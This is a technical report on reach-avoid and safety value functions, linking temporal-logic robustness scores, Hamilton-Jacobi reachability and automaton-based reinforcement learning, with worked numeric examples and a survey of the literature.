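# Reach-avoid and safety value functions in reinforcement learning: from temporal-logic specifications to Bellman equations

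## Temporal logic, trajectories and scores: the background

A value function assigns each state of a controlled system the best score the system can still achieve from there. In most reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, the score is a sum of rewards over time. Reach-avoid and safety value functions instead score a motion by its single best or worst moment. For a drone among buildings, the safety value of a position is the smallest clearance along the best flight from there. If this value is negative, a crash is already unavoidable.

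Reach-avoid and safety value functions come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the part of control theory that studies which states a system can reach and which it can avoid. They also come from temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time, such as "reach the charger, and touch no wall on the way". Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* that control theorists maximise the same quantities in reachability problems that logicians attach to "eventually", "always" and "until".

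### States, policies and the Bellman equation

The system has a state xₜ at each whole-numbered time t. A controller picks an action aₜ, and a fixed rule f gives the next state:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ)

The system is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, while others also use the history.

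A robot moves between two rooms, 0 and 1, choosing at each time step which room to be in next. It earns a reward of 1 for each time step in room 1 and 0 for each time step in room 0. A discount factor γ = 0.9 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by 0.9ᵗ. The value function gives the total discounted reward of the best plan from each room. From room 1, the best plan is to stay, so the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From room 0, the best plan is to move to room 1 at once, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

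The Bellman equation expresses the same values without adding up an infinite series. Write R(x) for the reward in state x, and V+(x) for the highest value among the states reachable from x in one step. Then

V(x) = R(x) + γ·V+(x)

and indeed 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10, and 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10.

The right-hand side also works as an update that turns any guess V into a new function R + γ·V+. The true value function is a fixed point of this update, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged. A learner that starts from a wrong guess could get stuck if there were other fixed points. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d at every state. Then V+ and W+ also differ by at most d, because the best successor according to V is worth at most d less according to W, and vice versa. Adding the same reward to both leaves the gap unchanged, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γd. An update that shrinks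 the gap between any two functions by a constant factor below 1 is called a contraction. It cannot have two fixed points, because the largest gap d between them would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d = 0 when γ < 1. Repeated updates also converge to the one fixed point from any start. Starting from zero in the example, the guesses for room 1 are 1, 1.9 and 2.71 after the first three updates, and the largest error falls from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29.

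The argument fails without the discount. With no rewards and γ = 1, the equation becomes V = V+, and every constant function solves it. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, the least fixed point is the constant −1, the greatest is the constant 1, and an update started at 0 stays at 0. The undiscounted equations for best and worst moments have the same defect.

### The temporal operators

Temporal logic entered computer science through Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, who wanted to reason about programs that run without end, such as operating systems. The classical notion of correctness, that a program halts with the right output, is no use for a program that should never halt. Pnueli reduced the common notions of correctness to two. Invariance means that something holds throughout the run, and eventuality means that whenever one thing happens, another follows sooner or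 later. To write them down Pnueli adapted two operators from tense logic, a field that philosophers had developed:

- G p, "always p": p holds now and at every later time.
- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later time.

"Every request gets an answer" becomes G(request → F answer). Pnueli departed from the tense logic he drew on by counting the present as part of the future, and later authors kept this convention.

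The 1977 paper has only these two operators. Two more belong to the logic in its later form, when it had become a general tool for reasoning about sequences of states, as in Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*:

- X p, "next p": p holds one step from now.
- q U r, "q until r": r holds at some time, and q holds up to then.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines the temporal operators X (next), U (until), F (eventually) and G (always) with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). An LTL formula is a specification, which a trajectory either satisfies or violates. The operators can be nested, and their order matters. GF r means that r holds infinitely often, as when a robot must keep returning to a charger, while FG r means that r holds at every step from some time on. F r is equivalent to "true until r", and G q to "not eventually not q", so U and X, together with the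 logical connectives, are enough to write every LTL formula, as Sharpless and colleagues (2026) recall in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*.

### From true and false to a number

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, start with two signals that satisfy the same requirement: whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal satisfies it comfortably, while the other satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise causes a violation. Because a true-or-false verdict doesn't capture this difference, they defined a signal's robustness degree as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict.

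That distance is usually out of reach, since it requires the set of all satisfying signals. Their practical substitute is a score that follows the structure of the formula. Each basic condition gets a number, positive where it holds and negative where it fails. "And" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum, and the temporal operators become minima and maxima over time. Let r be a function of the state that is at least 0 inside the goal, and q one that is at least 0 where it is safe. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness score of a formula φ at time t:

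| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| r | r(xₜ) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| X φ | ρ(φ, t+1) |
| F φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, s) over all s ≥ t |
| G φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, s) over all s ≥ t |
| φ U ψ | the maximum over s ≥ t of: the smaller of ρ(ψ, s) and the worst ρ(φ, k) for k from t to s |

The score of a whole trajectory is its score at time 0. The sign shows whether the trajectory satisfies the specification, and the size gives a margin. Fainekos and Pappas proved that, when the basic conditions are scored by distance, any signal that stays closer to the original than the size of the score gives the same result. This margin can be smaller than necessary. In their example, the signal stays at 0 and the requirement is "always in (−1, 2) or in (−2, 1)". The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction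 and still meet the requirement, but the score is only 1 because each interval alone leaves room for only 1.

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler restated the score for conditions of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f can be any real-valued function. Value functions use the same form. The score then has the units of f and doesn't have to be a distance in space.

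So and colleagues and Sharpless and colleagues both take a score of at least 0 to mean satisfaction, but Fainekos and Pappas warn that a score of exactly 0 does not settle whether the specification holds. On the boundary r = 0, both r and "not r" score 0, although they cannot both be true. Infinite time creates another problem. A robot that halves its distance to a point at every step never arrives, yet its scores for "eventually there" climb towards 0 and their upper limit is 0. So and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the basic conditions take only finitely many values, so that the scores reach their maximum at some moment.

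The score also does not measure timing. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive within a time window. One stays positive for most of the window, one spikes briefly, and one only just meets the deadline. All three peak at the same height, so they get the same score. Donzé and Maler proposed a separate measure of tolerance to shifts in time, and *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) studies tolerance in space and time together. The value functions discussed from here on use only the spatial score.

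### A trajectory scored by hand

Suppose a robot passes through five states and then stays in the last one forever. Its goal and safety functions take these values:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (goal) | −3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| q (safety) | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| worst q so far | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| smaller of r and worst q so far | −3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

"Eventually r" scores 4, the highest entry in the row for r, at time 3. "Always q" scores −1, the lowest entry in the row for q, also at time 3, when the robot is deepest in the goal but also in the hazard. For "q until r", each entry in the bottom row is the score the robot would get if its arrival counted at that time. The highest is 1, at time 2, so the robot satisfies "q until r" with a margin of 1. It reaches the goal before it enters the hazard, and entering the hazard later doesn't affect this score.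 The stricter specification "eventually r and always q" scores −1, the smaller of 4 and −1, so the robot violates it.

Each of these scores applies to one complete trajectory. The value of a formula at a state x is the highest score among all trajectories that start at x. This is called the avoid value for "always q", the reach value for "eventually r", and the reach-avoid value for "q until r". The reach-avoid value has its own Bellman equation, which uses maxima and minima where the ordinary Bellman equation uses a sum.

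### Why a sum of rewards ranks trajectories differently

If we instead reward the robot for being in the goal and penalize it for collisions, ordinary reinforcement learning can prefer a path that collides to one that doesn't. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step in the goal and a penalty of C for each collision, with γ = 0.9. One path enters the goal at step 1, stays there, and hits something at step 100. Another arrives one step later and never hits anything. Before the penalty, the first path is worth 9 and the second 8.1. Discounting shrinks the penalty to 0.9¹⁰⁰·C, so the colliding path has the higher return unless C is above roughly 34,000. If the collision happens at step 200, C has to be above 1.2 billion. No fixed penalty is large enough for every case. By contrast, the score for "always q" is negative for the first path and at least 0 for the second, whenever the collision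 happens.

Summing the goal scores themselves works no better for "eventually r", because the sum can rank a trajectory that misses the goal above one that reaches it. A robot that hovers just outside the goal, with r = −1 at five successive steps, totals −5. A robot with values −3, −3, 1, −3, −3 reaches the goal at the third step but totals only −11.

A large enough collision penalty can fix this in special cases. If an episode lasts exactly T steps, with no discount and a reward between 0 and 1 per step, a penalty above T ranks every safe path above every colliding one. But it still gives no credit for passing a wall at a metre rather than a centimetre. According to So and colleagues, people in practice adjust the weights repeatedly until the behaviour looks right. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, object that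 a weighted sum is ambiguous, because a higher total need not mean that the robot is closer to completing the task. A more systematic approach adds an automaton, a finite-state machine that records how much of the specification the robot has met, and rewards progress through it.

Scoring a trajectory by its extremes also discards information. Li and colleagues give the example of a trajectory with positions 11, 6 and 7, whose task is to be between 5 and 10 at some time. The positions score −1, 1 and 2, so the trajectory scores 2, the maximum. Changing the first two positions cannot lower the score below 2, because position 7 alone secures it. This dependence on extremes is mostly desirable for a safety requirement, since the worst moment does the damage. For a learner, however, it means that most of a trajectory may have no effect on the score.

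### Which "until"?

Definitions of "q until r" differ on whether q must also hold at the moment r comes true. Fainekos and Pappas call the version that requires this "matching" and the other "non-matching", and they treat the non-matching version as standard for LTL. Li and colleagues and So and colleagues also use the non-matching version. Some papers use both. Donzé and Maler require q at that moment in their true-or-false definition but not in their definition of the score. Sharpless and colleagues require it in their score, but a proof in their appendix uses the non-matching version.

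On the five-step trajectory, the matching version gives a score of 1 and the non-matching version gives 2, because the non-matching version leaves out the safety value at the moment of arrival. The choice of version can also change the verdict. If q were −1 at time 2, the robot would enter the goal at a point inside the hazard. The matching version would then give −1, a violation, while the non-matching version would still give 2.

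The rest of this report uses the matching convention, in which q must also hold at the moment the trajectory reaches r. This convention suits safety, and it is the one the reach-avoid Bellman equation computes. Matching "q until r" can be written in the non-matching convention as "q until (q and r)".

The choice matters most when "until" sits inside "always". Under the matching convention,

G(q U r) = GF r ∧ G q

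so "always (q until r)" means "r infinitely often, and q always". Sharpless and colleagues derive this for the scores, and a short argument shows why it holds. From any time s, the score of "q until r" is at most q at time s, because the worst q so far includes that moment, and it is at most the best r from s onwards. Taking the minimum over all s, the left side cannot exceed the right. Conversely, from any s the robot can count its arrival at the best later visit to r, and it then scores at least the smaller of that r and the worst q of the whole trajectory. The five-step example agrees. The robot ends up parked where r = 1, so "r infinitely often" scores 1, "always q" scores −1, and the smaller is −1. Computed directly, "q until r" started at time 3 scores −1, and no other starting time gives less.

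With the non-matching "until", the formula is weaker. It requires only that r hold infinitely often and that q or r hold at every moment, so a trajectory on which r always holds and q never does would satisfy it. For example, if r means "at the charger" and q means "off the road", a robot parked permanently at a charger in the middle of the road would satisfy the formula.

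## Reach, avoid and reach-avoid values by dynamic programming

The avoid, reach and reach-avoid values are each the best score over infinitely many trajectories. Dynamic programming computes them one step at a time by splitting each trajectory into its first state and the rest, which is itself a trajectory starting one step later. Control theorists developed the theory between the late 1980s and 2015, mostly in continuous time and often for aircraft collision avoidance. In discrete time, deriving the three equations takes only a few lines of algebra.

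### Splitting off the first moment

With its first value set apart, the score of "always q" is

min{q(x₀), q(x₁), q(x₂), …} = min{ q(x₀), min{q(x₁), q(x₂), …} }

The inner minimum is the score of the trajectory that starts at x₁. The robot is already at x₀, so it cannot change q(x₀). It can choose x₁ and everything after, and a higher score for the rest never lowers the total. The best plan therefore moves to the successor with the highest avoid value and continues as well as possible from there. The rest then scores V+, which gives the avoid equation:

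V = min{q, V+}

"Eventually r" works the same way with maxima in place of minima, and the reach equation is

V = max{r, V+}

For "q until r", every arrival time gives a score, and the best one counts. Arriving at time 0 scores min{q(x₀), r(x₀)}. Every later arrival has q(x₀) among its safety values, so it scores the smaller of q(x₀) and whatever the same arrival would score on the trajectory from x₁. Write S for the "until" score of the trajectory from x₁. The total is then

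max{ min{q(x₀), r(x₀)}, min{q(x₀), S} } = min{ q(x₀), max{r(x₀), S} }

The two sides agree because capping two numbers at q(x₀) and taking the larger is the same as taking the larger and then capping it. The best possible S is V+, so the reach-avoid equation is

V = min{q, max{r, V+}}

The inner maximum takes the larger of the value of counting the arrival now and the value of moving on. The outer minimum caps the result at the current safety value. Under the non-matching "until", an arrival at time 0 scores r(x₀) alone, and the same derivation gives V = max{r, min{q, V+}}.

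### Seven cells worked by hand

Suppose a robot moves along a row of seven cells. At each step it hops one or two cells to the right, except that from cell 6 it can only hop to cell 7, where it stays forever. Cells 3, 4 and 6 are hazards, and cells 2 and 6 are goals, so cell 6 is both.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (goal) | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 4 | −3 |
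| q (safety) | 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| avoid value | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| reach value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| reach-avoid value | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Because the robot never moves left, a single pass from right to left fills in the last three rows. In cell 7 the robot stands still, so its avoid value is q = 1, its reach value is r = −3, and its reach-avoid value is the smaller of the two, −3. Cell 5 has cells 6 and 7 as successors, and its values are:

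- avoid: min{3, max{−2, 1}} = 1
- reach: max{−4, max{4, −3}} = 4
- reach-avoid: min{3, max{−4, max{−2, −3}}} = −2

From cell 5 the robot can stay safe by jumping over cell 6, and it can reach a goal by landing in cell 6, but it cannot reach a goal safely. Taking the smaller of the avoid and reach values would give 1, which is wrong because the two values depend on different hops. In cell 2 the avoid value is −1 because the hazard in cells 3 and 4 is too wide to jump, but the reach-avoid value is still 1 because the robot is already in a goal and "until" places no condition on what happens afterwards.

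### Many solutions, one of them right

The values in cell 7 came from the definitions; the equations alone would not have determined them. Suppose a system has a single state that the robot can never leave, so that V+ = V. If r = −1 there, the reach equation becomes V = max{−1, V}, and every V of at least −1 solves it. One solution is V = 5, which would mean that the robot reaches a goal, although there is no goal. If q = 1, the avoid equation becomes V = min{1, V}, and every V of at most 1 solves it. One solution is V = −5, which would mean that the robot is certain to crash, although the state is safe.

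The reach value is the least solution of its equation. It is a solution, so it remains to show that every solution V is at least as large. At every state, V is at least r and at least as high as V at every successor, so V never rises along a trajectory. Its value at the start is therefore at least its value at time t, which is at least r at time t. This holds for every time and every trajectory, so V is at least the reach value.

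The true avoid value is the greatest solution of the avoid equation. Any solution V is at most q and at most V+. If the robot always moves to the successor with the highest V, then V never falls along the path, and q never drops below the starting state's V. The robot therefore scores at least that V, so no solution can exceed the true avoid value.

The reach-avoid value is again the least solution of the reach-avoid equation, by the same argument as for reach but with q as a cap at every step. The greatest solution is the value of a weaker task, "reach r safely, or stay safe forever". In the example, any number from −3 to 1 solves the equation in cell 7. Choosing 1 instead of −3 raises the value of cell 5 from −2 to 1. A planner that used this solution would wrongly report that the robot can complete the task from cell 5, where it can only stay safe.

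The starting guess determines which solution the iteration reaches. For example, if the avoid update starts from V = −5 in all seven cells, V stays at −5. If it starts from V = q, then after k sweeps over all states, V is the best worst-moment score over the next k steps. In a system with N states, N sweeps are enough, because any path of N steps visits some state twice and the robot can repeat that loop forever. The reach update has to start from r, and the reach-avoid update from min{q, r}.

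Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, describe this problem for continuous systems on a grid. They clip the distance to the hazard to lie between −L and L, start the avoid update from that distance, and interpolate when the next state falls between grid points. The update is not a contraction, and they note that every constant below −L is also a fixed point. As a result, an engineer who has solved the problem for one vehicle cannot safely use the solution as the starting guess for a similar one. They address this with a form of discounting.

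### The continuous-time equation and its history

Barron and Ishii (1989), in *The Bellman equation for minimizing the maximum cost*, studied the control problem of minimizing the largest cost along a trajectory. With −q as the cost, this is the avoid problem with the sign reversed. *On a System of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Inequalities* extends the problem by adding a final-state cost to the maximum.

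*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) presents a method for verifying safety for all starting states at once, whereas a simulation checks only one trajectory at a time. In its main example, two aircraft count as colliding when they come within five miles of each other. The backward reachable set contains every state from which a worst-case opponent can force a collision within a given time. These are the states whose avoid value is zero or negative. The set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards.

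Their proof turns the question into a game whose outcome depends only on the final state. The evading pilot could therefore fly through the collision zone and still count as safe by leaving before time runs out. Mitchell and colleagues prevent this by letting the opponent freeze the motion while the aircraft is inside the zone. In the discrete avoid equation, the minimum with q prevents the same error, because an unsafe state still counts after the robot leaves it.

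An older method computed the shortest time in which the opponent can force a collision. That time can jump at the edge of the reachable set, which makes it hard to compute accurately on a grid. It is constant outside the set, so a pilot who is still safe can't use it to decide which way to steer. The value function of Mitchell and colleagues is continuous and provides information both inside and outside the set.

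Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (journal version 2011), added the goal. In their example, two aircraft must each pass through a "target window", a region they must reach on schedule, while staying clear of each other in uncertain wind. The paper treats two tasks: being in the target exactly at the deadline, and reaching it at any time before the deadline. To get from the first to the second, it uses a freezing technique from an earlier paper, which multiplies the velocity by an extra control between 0 and 1 so that the controller can stop the motion on arrival. Every term in the resulting equation is continuous, whereas earlier reach-avoid methods either worked only for linear systems or led to equations with a discontinuous term, which standard solvers handle badly.

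Fisac, Chen, Tomlin and Sastry (2015) extended the theory to goals and hazards that move. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, restate the result with the signs that make higher values better:

min{ q − V, max{ r − V, ∂V/∂t + maxₐ ∇V·f(x, a) } } = 0, with V = min{q, r} at the deadline

V now depends on time as well as on the state, f gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state, and ∇V is the gradient of V. The equation is the discrete one in another form. Subtracting V from both sides of V = min{q, max{r, V+}} gives

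min{ q − V, max{ r − V, V+ − V } } = 0

As the time step shrinks, V+ − V becomes the rate at which V changes along the best available motion, which is the last term in the continuous equation. Where V lies strictly between r and q, this rate must be zero, so V stays constant along that motion. Elsewhere, V equals either r, because stopping now is best, or q, because no later moment on the best path is worse than the present one.

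V often has kinks, where it has no gradient, for instance at states where passing an obstacle on the left or the right is equally good. The theorems therefore concern "viscosity solutions", which are defined using smooth functions that touch V from above or below to test the equation at a kink. Most of these papers also include an opponent, such as wind or another pilot. The maximum over actions then becomes a maximum over the controller's actions of the minimum over the opponent's actions.

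The condition at the deadline determines which solution is correct. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) show that reach, avoid and reach-avoid problems all obey the equation above and differ only in their choices of r and q and in the deadline condition. For the avoid problem, r drops out of the equation and V = q at the deadline. They also prove that, without the deadline condition, every solution lies between min{q, r} and q, the same range as in cell 7. In the discrete update, the starting guess of q, r or min{q, r} serves as the deadline condition. A problem with no deadline has no such condition, and a learner that starts from arbitrary network weights also lacks the right starting guess.

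### Building formulas out of reachable sets

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2018), in *Signal Temporal Logic meets Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, connected these computations to a whole logic. Signal temporal logic adds time windows to the temporal operators, so that F[0,5] p means "p at some moment in the next five seconds". They matched each operator to an operation on sets of states:

| Formula | States from which the system can satisfy it |
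|---|---|
| φ U ψ | those that can reach the set for ψ while staying in the set for φ |
| G φ | all except those from which a violation of φ is unavoidable |
| φ ∧ ψ | the intersection of the two sets, with restricted controls |
| φ ∨ ψ | the union of the two sets |
| ¬φ | the complement, for a basic condition |

A complicated formula then becomes a sequence of reachability problems, solved from the inside out. The set for each inner formula serves as the target or the constraint in the next problem. There is one problem for each "until" or "always" operator, with "eventually" counting as an "until". Chen and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to basic conditions. This matters because a robot may be able to satisfy either φ or "not φ" from the same state. From cell 5, for example, it can land in cell 6 or jump over it.

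"And" is the hardest connective to handle. Cell 5 lies in the set for "eventually r" and in the set for "always q", yet no single plan from there satisfies both. Chen and colleagues call this a control conflict, and it can also arise with "until". To avoid it, they solve for one formula first, collect all the controls that keep its value from falling, and then solve for the second formula using only those controls. In cell 5, only the hop to cell 7 keeps the avoid value from falling. With that restriction the best goal score is max{−4, −3} = −3, which is negative, so cell 5 is no longer wrongly counted as satisfying both formulas.

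The restriction can also exclude too much, because it prevents the robot from giving up safety margin it could spare. Chen and colleagues tested it on a cart with limited acceleration that must be both close to a given point and moving slowly at second 5. Because the two conditions apply at the same instant, they could treat them as a single target and compute the exact set. The set from their method lay inside the exact one and missed some states from which the cart could have succeeded. They add that solving for the formulas in a different order can give a different set of controls, and they leave the choice of order open.

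Their largest example is a car that wants to overtake a slow one while a third car drives in the left lane at an unknown speed. For 25 seconds the car must always be able to get back into the right lane within 5 seconds, a requirement with "eventually" nested inside "always". It must also avoid collisions until it has passed the slow car or settled in behind it. Computing the value function took about 8 hours on a laptop for this example and about 3 for a left turn at a yellow light. Small wheeled robots then drove both scenarios. They overtook or turned when the other car moved quickly, and held back when it was slow. In one left-turn run the robot drifted slightly over the stop line, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the coarse grid and to a controller that switches between extreme commands.

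Later papers clarified the limits of this kind of composition. Jiang, Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call the fault in plain intersections the "leaking corner" problem. Their algorithm records whether the computed set for each part of a formula is exact, too large or too small, and rejects formulas in which the errors conflict. Rousseas and Dimarogonas (2026), in *An Operator-Based Approach to STL*, observe that most methods in this family handle at most one level of nesting, which is also the depth of the overtaking formula.

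When the controller acts alone, the value of "A or B" is exactly the better of the two tasks' values, since the controller can choose which task to do. This can fail when there is an opponent. In an example by Hirsch and colleagues, a point starts at −2 on a line and has 4 seconds to complete either of two tasks. The first is to enter the interval from −1 to 1 at any time, and the second is to end below 1. The controller can't guarantee either task separately, because the opponent can push the point left so that it never enters the interval, or right so that it ends above 1. But the point always completes at least one of the tasks, because it must cross the interval to end above 1.

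Some compositions are exact. Chen, Li and Yin consider a robot that must reach several targets in a fixed order. They solve for the last target first and work backward. For each earlier target, they replace the goal score with the smaller of that score and the value of reaching the remaining targets, so an arrival counts only if the robot can still finish from there. They prove that this gives exactly the set of states from which the robot can reach every target in order. In a test with two targets, the computed set matched one they had derived by hand.

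### What a grid costs

All of these methods store a value for every cell of a grid over the state space. The number of cells is the number of points per axis raised to the power of the dimension. The table assumes 100 points per axis, 8 bytes per cell, and a computer that updates a billion cells per second.

| Dimensions | Cells | Memory | Time for one sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ (ten thousand) | 80 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
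| 4 | 10⁸ (a hundred million) | 800 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² (a trillion) | 8 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes | about 3,200 years |

Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2005 that users could explore systems with one to three dimensions interactively, and that four or five were slow but feasible. In 2018 Chen, Tam and colleagues still put the practical limit at about five. Their overtaking problem has five dimensions, four for the car's position, heading and speed, and one for the position of the car in the left lane. Graphics processors have since made small problems much faster, and Chen, Li and Yin report a few seconds for systems with two and three dimensions. But each further dimension still multiplies the work by 100. A drone has six dimensions from position and velocity alone. Including its orientation and rotation makes twelve, which requires 10²⁴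 cells.

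## Temporal logic in reinforcement learning through automata and summed rewards

Grid methods are limited to a few dimensions and require a model of how the system moves. Another approach, which began around 2014 and is still widely used, learns by trial and error instead. It translates the formula into an automaton that tracks the robot's progress through the specification. The learner receives the automaton's state along with the robot's own and earns rewards when the automaton reaches certain states. The objective is again a discounted sum of rewards, so standard learning algorithms can maximize it.

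Most of this work also drops the assumption that an action always has the same effect. In a Markov decision process, the state and the action determine only the probability of each next state, and the learner does not know these probabilities. The aim is to find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, regardless of the margin.

### Pairing the robot with an automaton

Take the specification "reach A and B in either order, and never touch C", written F A ∧ F B ∧ G ¬C, where the three regions do not overlap. The robot's position alone is not enough to choose an action, because a robot standing between A and B needs to know which of them it has already visited. An automaton with five states supplies this information. Each row of the table gives the next automaton state for each place the robot can enter:

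| Automaton state | A | B | C | elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | A done | B done | failed | nothing yet |
| A done | A done | both done | failed | A done |
| B done | both done | B done | failed | B done |
| both done | both done | both done | failed | both done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The product of the two systems has one state for each pair (x, u), where x is the robot's state and u is the automaton's. At each step, the environment determines the robot's next state x′, and the table then gives the automaton's next state u′. A policy on these pairs needs no other memory.

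"Both done" is the accepting state. One widely used reward scheme comes from Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The robot earns 1 − γ_B for each step in an accepting state, where the discount factor is γ_B. Elsewhere it earns nothing, and the discount factor is γ, which is closer to 1. Writing E for the average over the random next states, the Bellman equation on the pairs is

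V(x, u) = γ · maxₐ E[V(x′, u′)] while A or B is still missing

V(x, both done) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · maxₐ E[V(x′, u′)]

V(x, failed) = 0

If the robot can avoid C forever once it has visited both regions, its value in "both done" is 1, because 1 = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · 1. A plan that is certain to reach that state in n steps has value γⁿ. Suppose A is one cell to the robot's left and B is two cells to its right, with no hazard nearby. Visiting A first takes 4 steps and visiting B first takes 5, so with γ = 0.99 the two plans have values 0.961 and 0.951.

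The "failed" state can lead to the right choice of action in some cases where no penalty for touching C can. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two actions. The first touches a hazard once and then always reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it leaves the robot stuck in the hazard forever. Only the second action can satisfy "no hazard until the goal", so it is the better choice for every p below 1. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty above 0.16 per step in the hazard makes the robot choose the second action when p = 0.1. No penalty does so when p = 0.3, because the total discounted penalty for being stuck is five times that for one touch, which gives the second action the higher expected penalty once p exceeds 0.2.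 An automaton treats the first touch as failure, and later touches make no difference.

This extra memory enlarges the state space. For k regions that can be visited in any order, the automaton needs one state for each possible set of visited regions, plus a "failed" state. That is 5 states for two regions and 1,025 for ten.

### Tasks that never end

If the robot must visit A and B again and again while avoiding C, the automaton starts a new round each time it reaches "both done", and the robot succeeds if it completes infinitely many rounds. This is Büchi acceptance, under which a run is accepting if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The definition also covers the earlier example, because a run that stays in "both done" visits it infinitely often.

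For some formulas, the trajectory alone does not determine the automaton's moves. Bozkurt and colleagues use the example "from some time on always a, or from some time on always b". No finite part of a trajectory shows that the final stretch has begun, so the automaton has two special moves, one for assuming that a will always hold from now on and one for assuming the same of b. The learner treats these moves as extra actions. It cannot undo a wrong choice within an episode, but it can choose differently in the next one. Such automata are called limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Every LTL formula has one, so the approach covers the whole logic, including deeply nested formulas that most methods based on reachable sets cannot handle.

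Choosing the rewards took several attempts. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, used a Rabin automaton, which has pairs of "good" and "bad" sets of states. A run is accepting if, for some pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. They gave good states a positive reward and bad states a negative one, and ran the learner once for each pair. According to their theorem, with a large enough penalty and discount factor, one of these learning runs finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1, if such a policy exists. Hahn and colleagues later found counterexamples, and Bozkurt and colleagues report that the method can fail when there are several pairs or when the robot can get caught in a region where no run is accepting.

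Hasanbeig and colleagues used limit-deterministic Büchi automata in their work on logically-constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL). *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the 2019 version of LCRL gave a constant reward in accepting states and used a single discount factor. The resulting sum depends on how often the robot visits accepting states, but the objective requires only that the visits continue forever. Suppose the reward is 1 − γ. A policy that always visits an accepting state every tenth step has a value of about 0.105 at γ = 0.99, and its value approaches 0.1 as γ approaches 1. A policy that fails with probability 80% and otherwise visits an accepting state at every step has a value of 0.2. The learner therefore prefers the policy that usually fails, and moving γ closer to 1 does not change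 this.

Bozkurt and colleagues fix this with their second discount factor, γ_B. If γ were 1, a run with b visits to accepting states would earn 1 − γ_Bᵇ, which approaches 1 as b grows, however far apart the visits are. They proved that a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ and γ_B approach 1, provided that 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − γ_B. The policy that visits an accepting state every tenth step has a value of 0.56 with γ = 0.99 and γ_B = 0.9, and 0.92 with γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99.

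### How close to 1 is close enough?

Suppose the robot has visited A and still needs to reach B. A safe route takes 10 steps, while a shortcut takes 3 but has a 5% chance of touching C. The safe route has value γ¹⁰ and the shortcut has value 0.95·γ³. At γ = 0.99 these values are 0.904 and 0.922, so the learner takes the shortcut, even though the safe route always succeeds. It takes the safe route only if γ is above about 0.9927. If the risk were 0.1%, γ would have to exceed 0.99985. How large γ must be thus depends on probabilities that the learner does not know.

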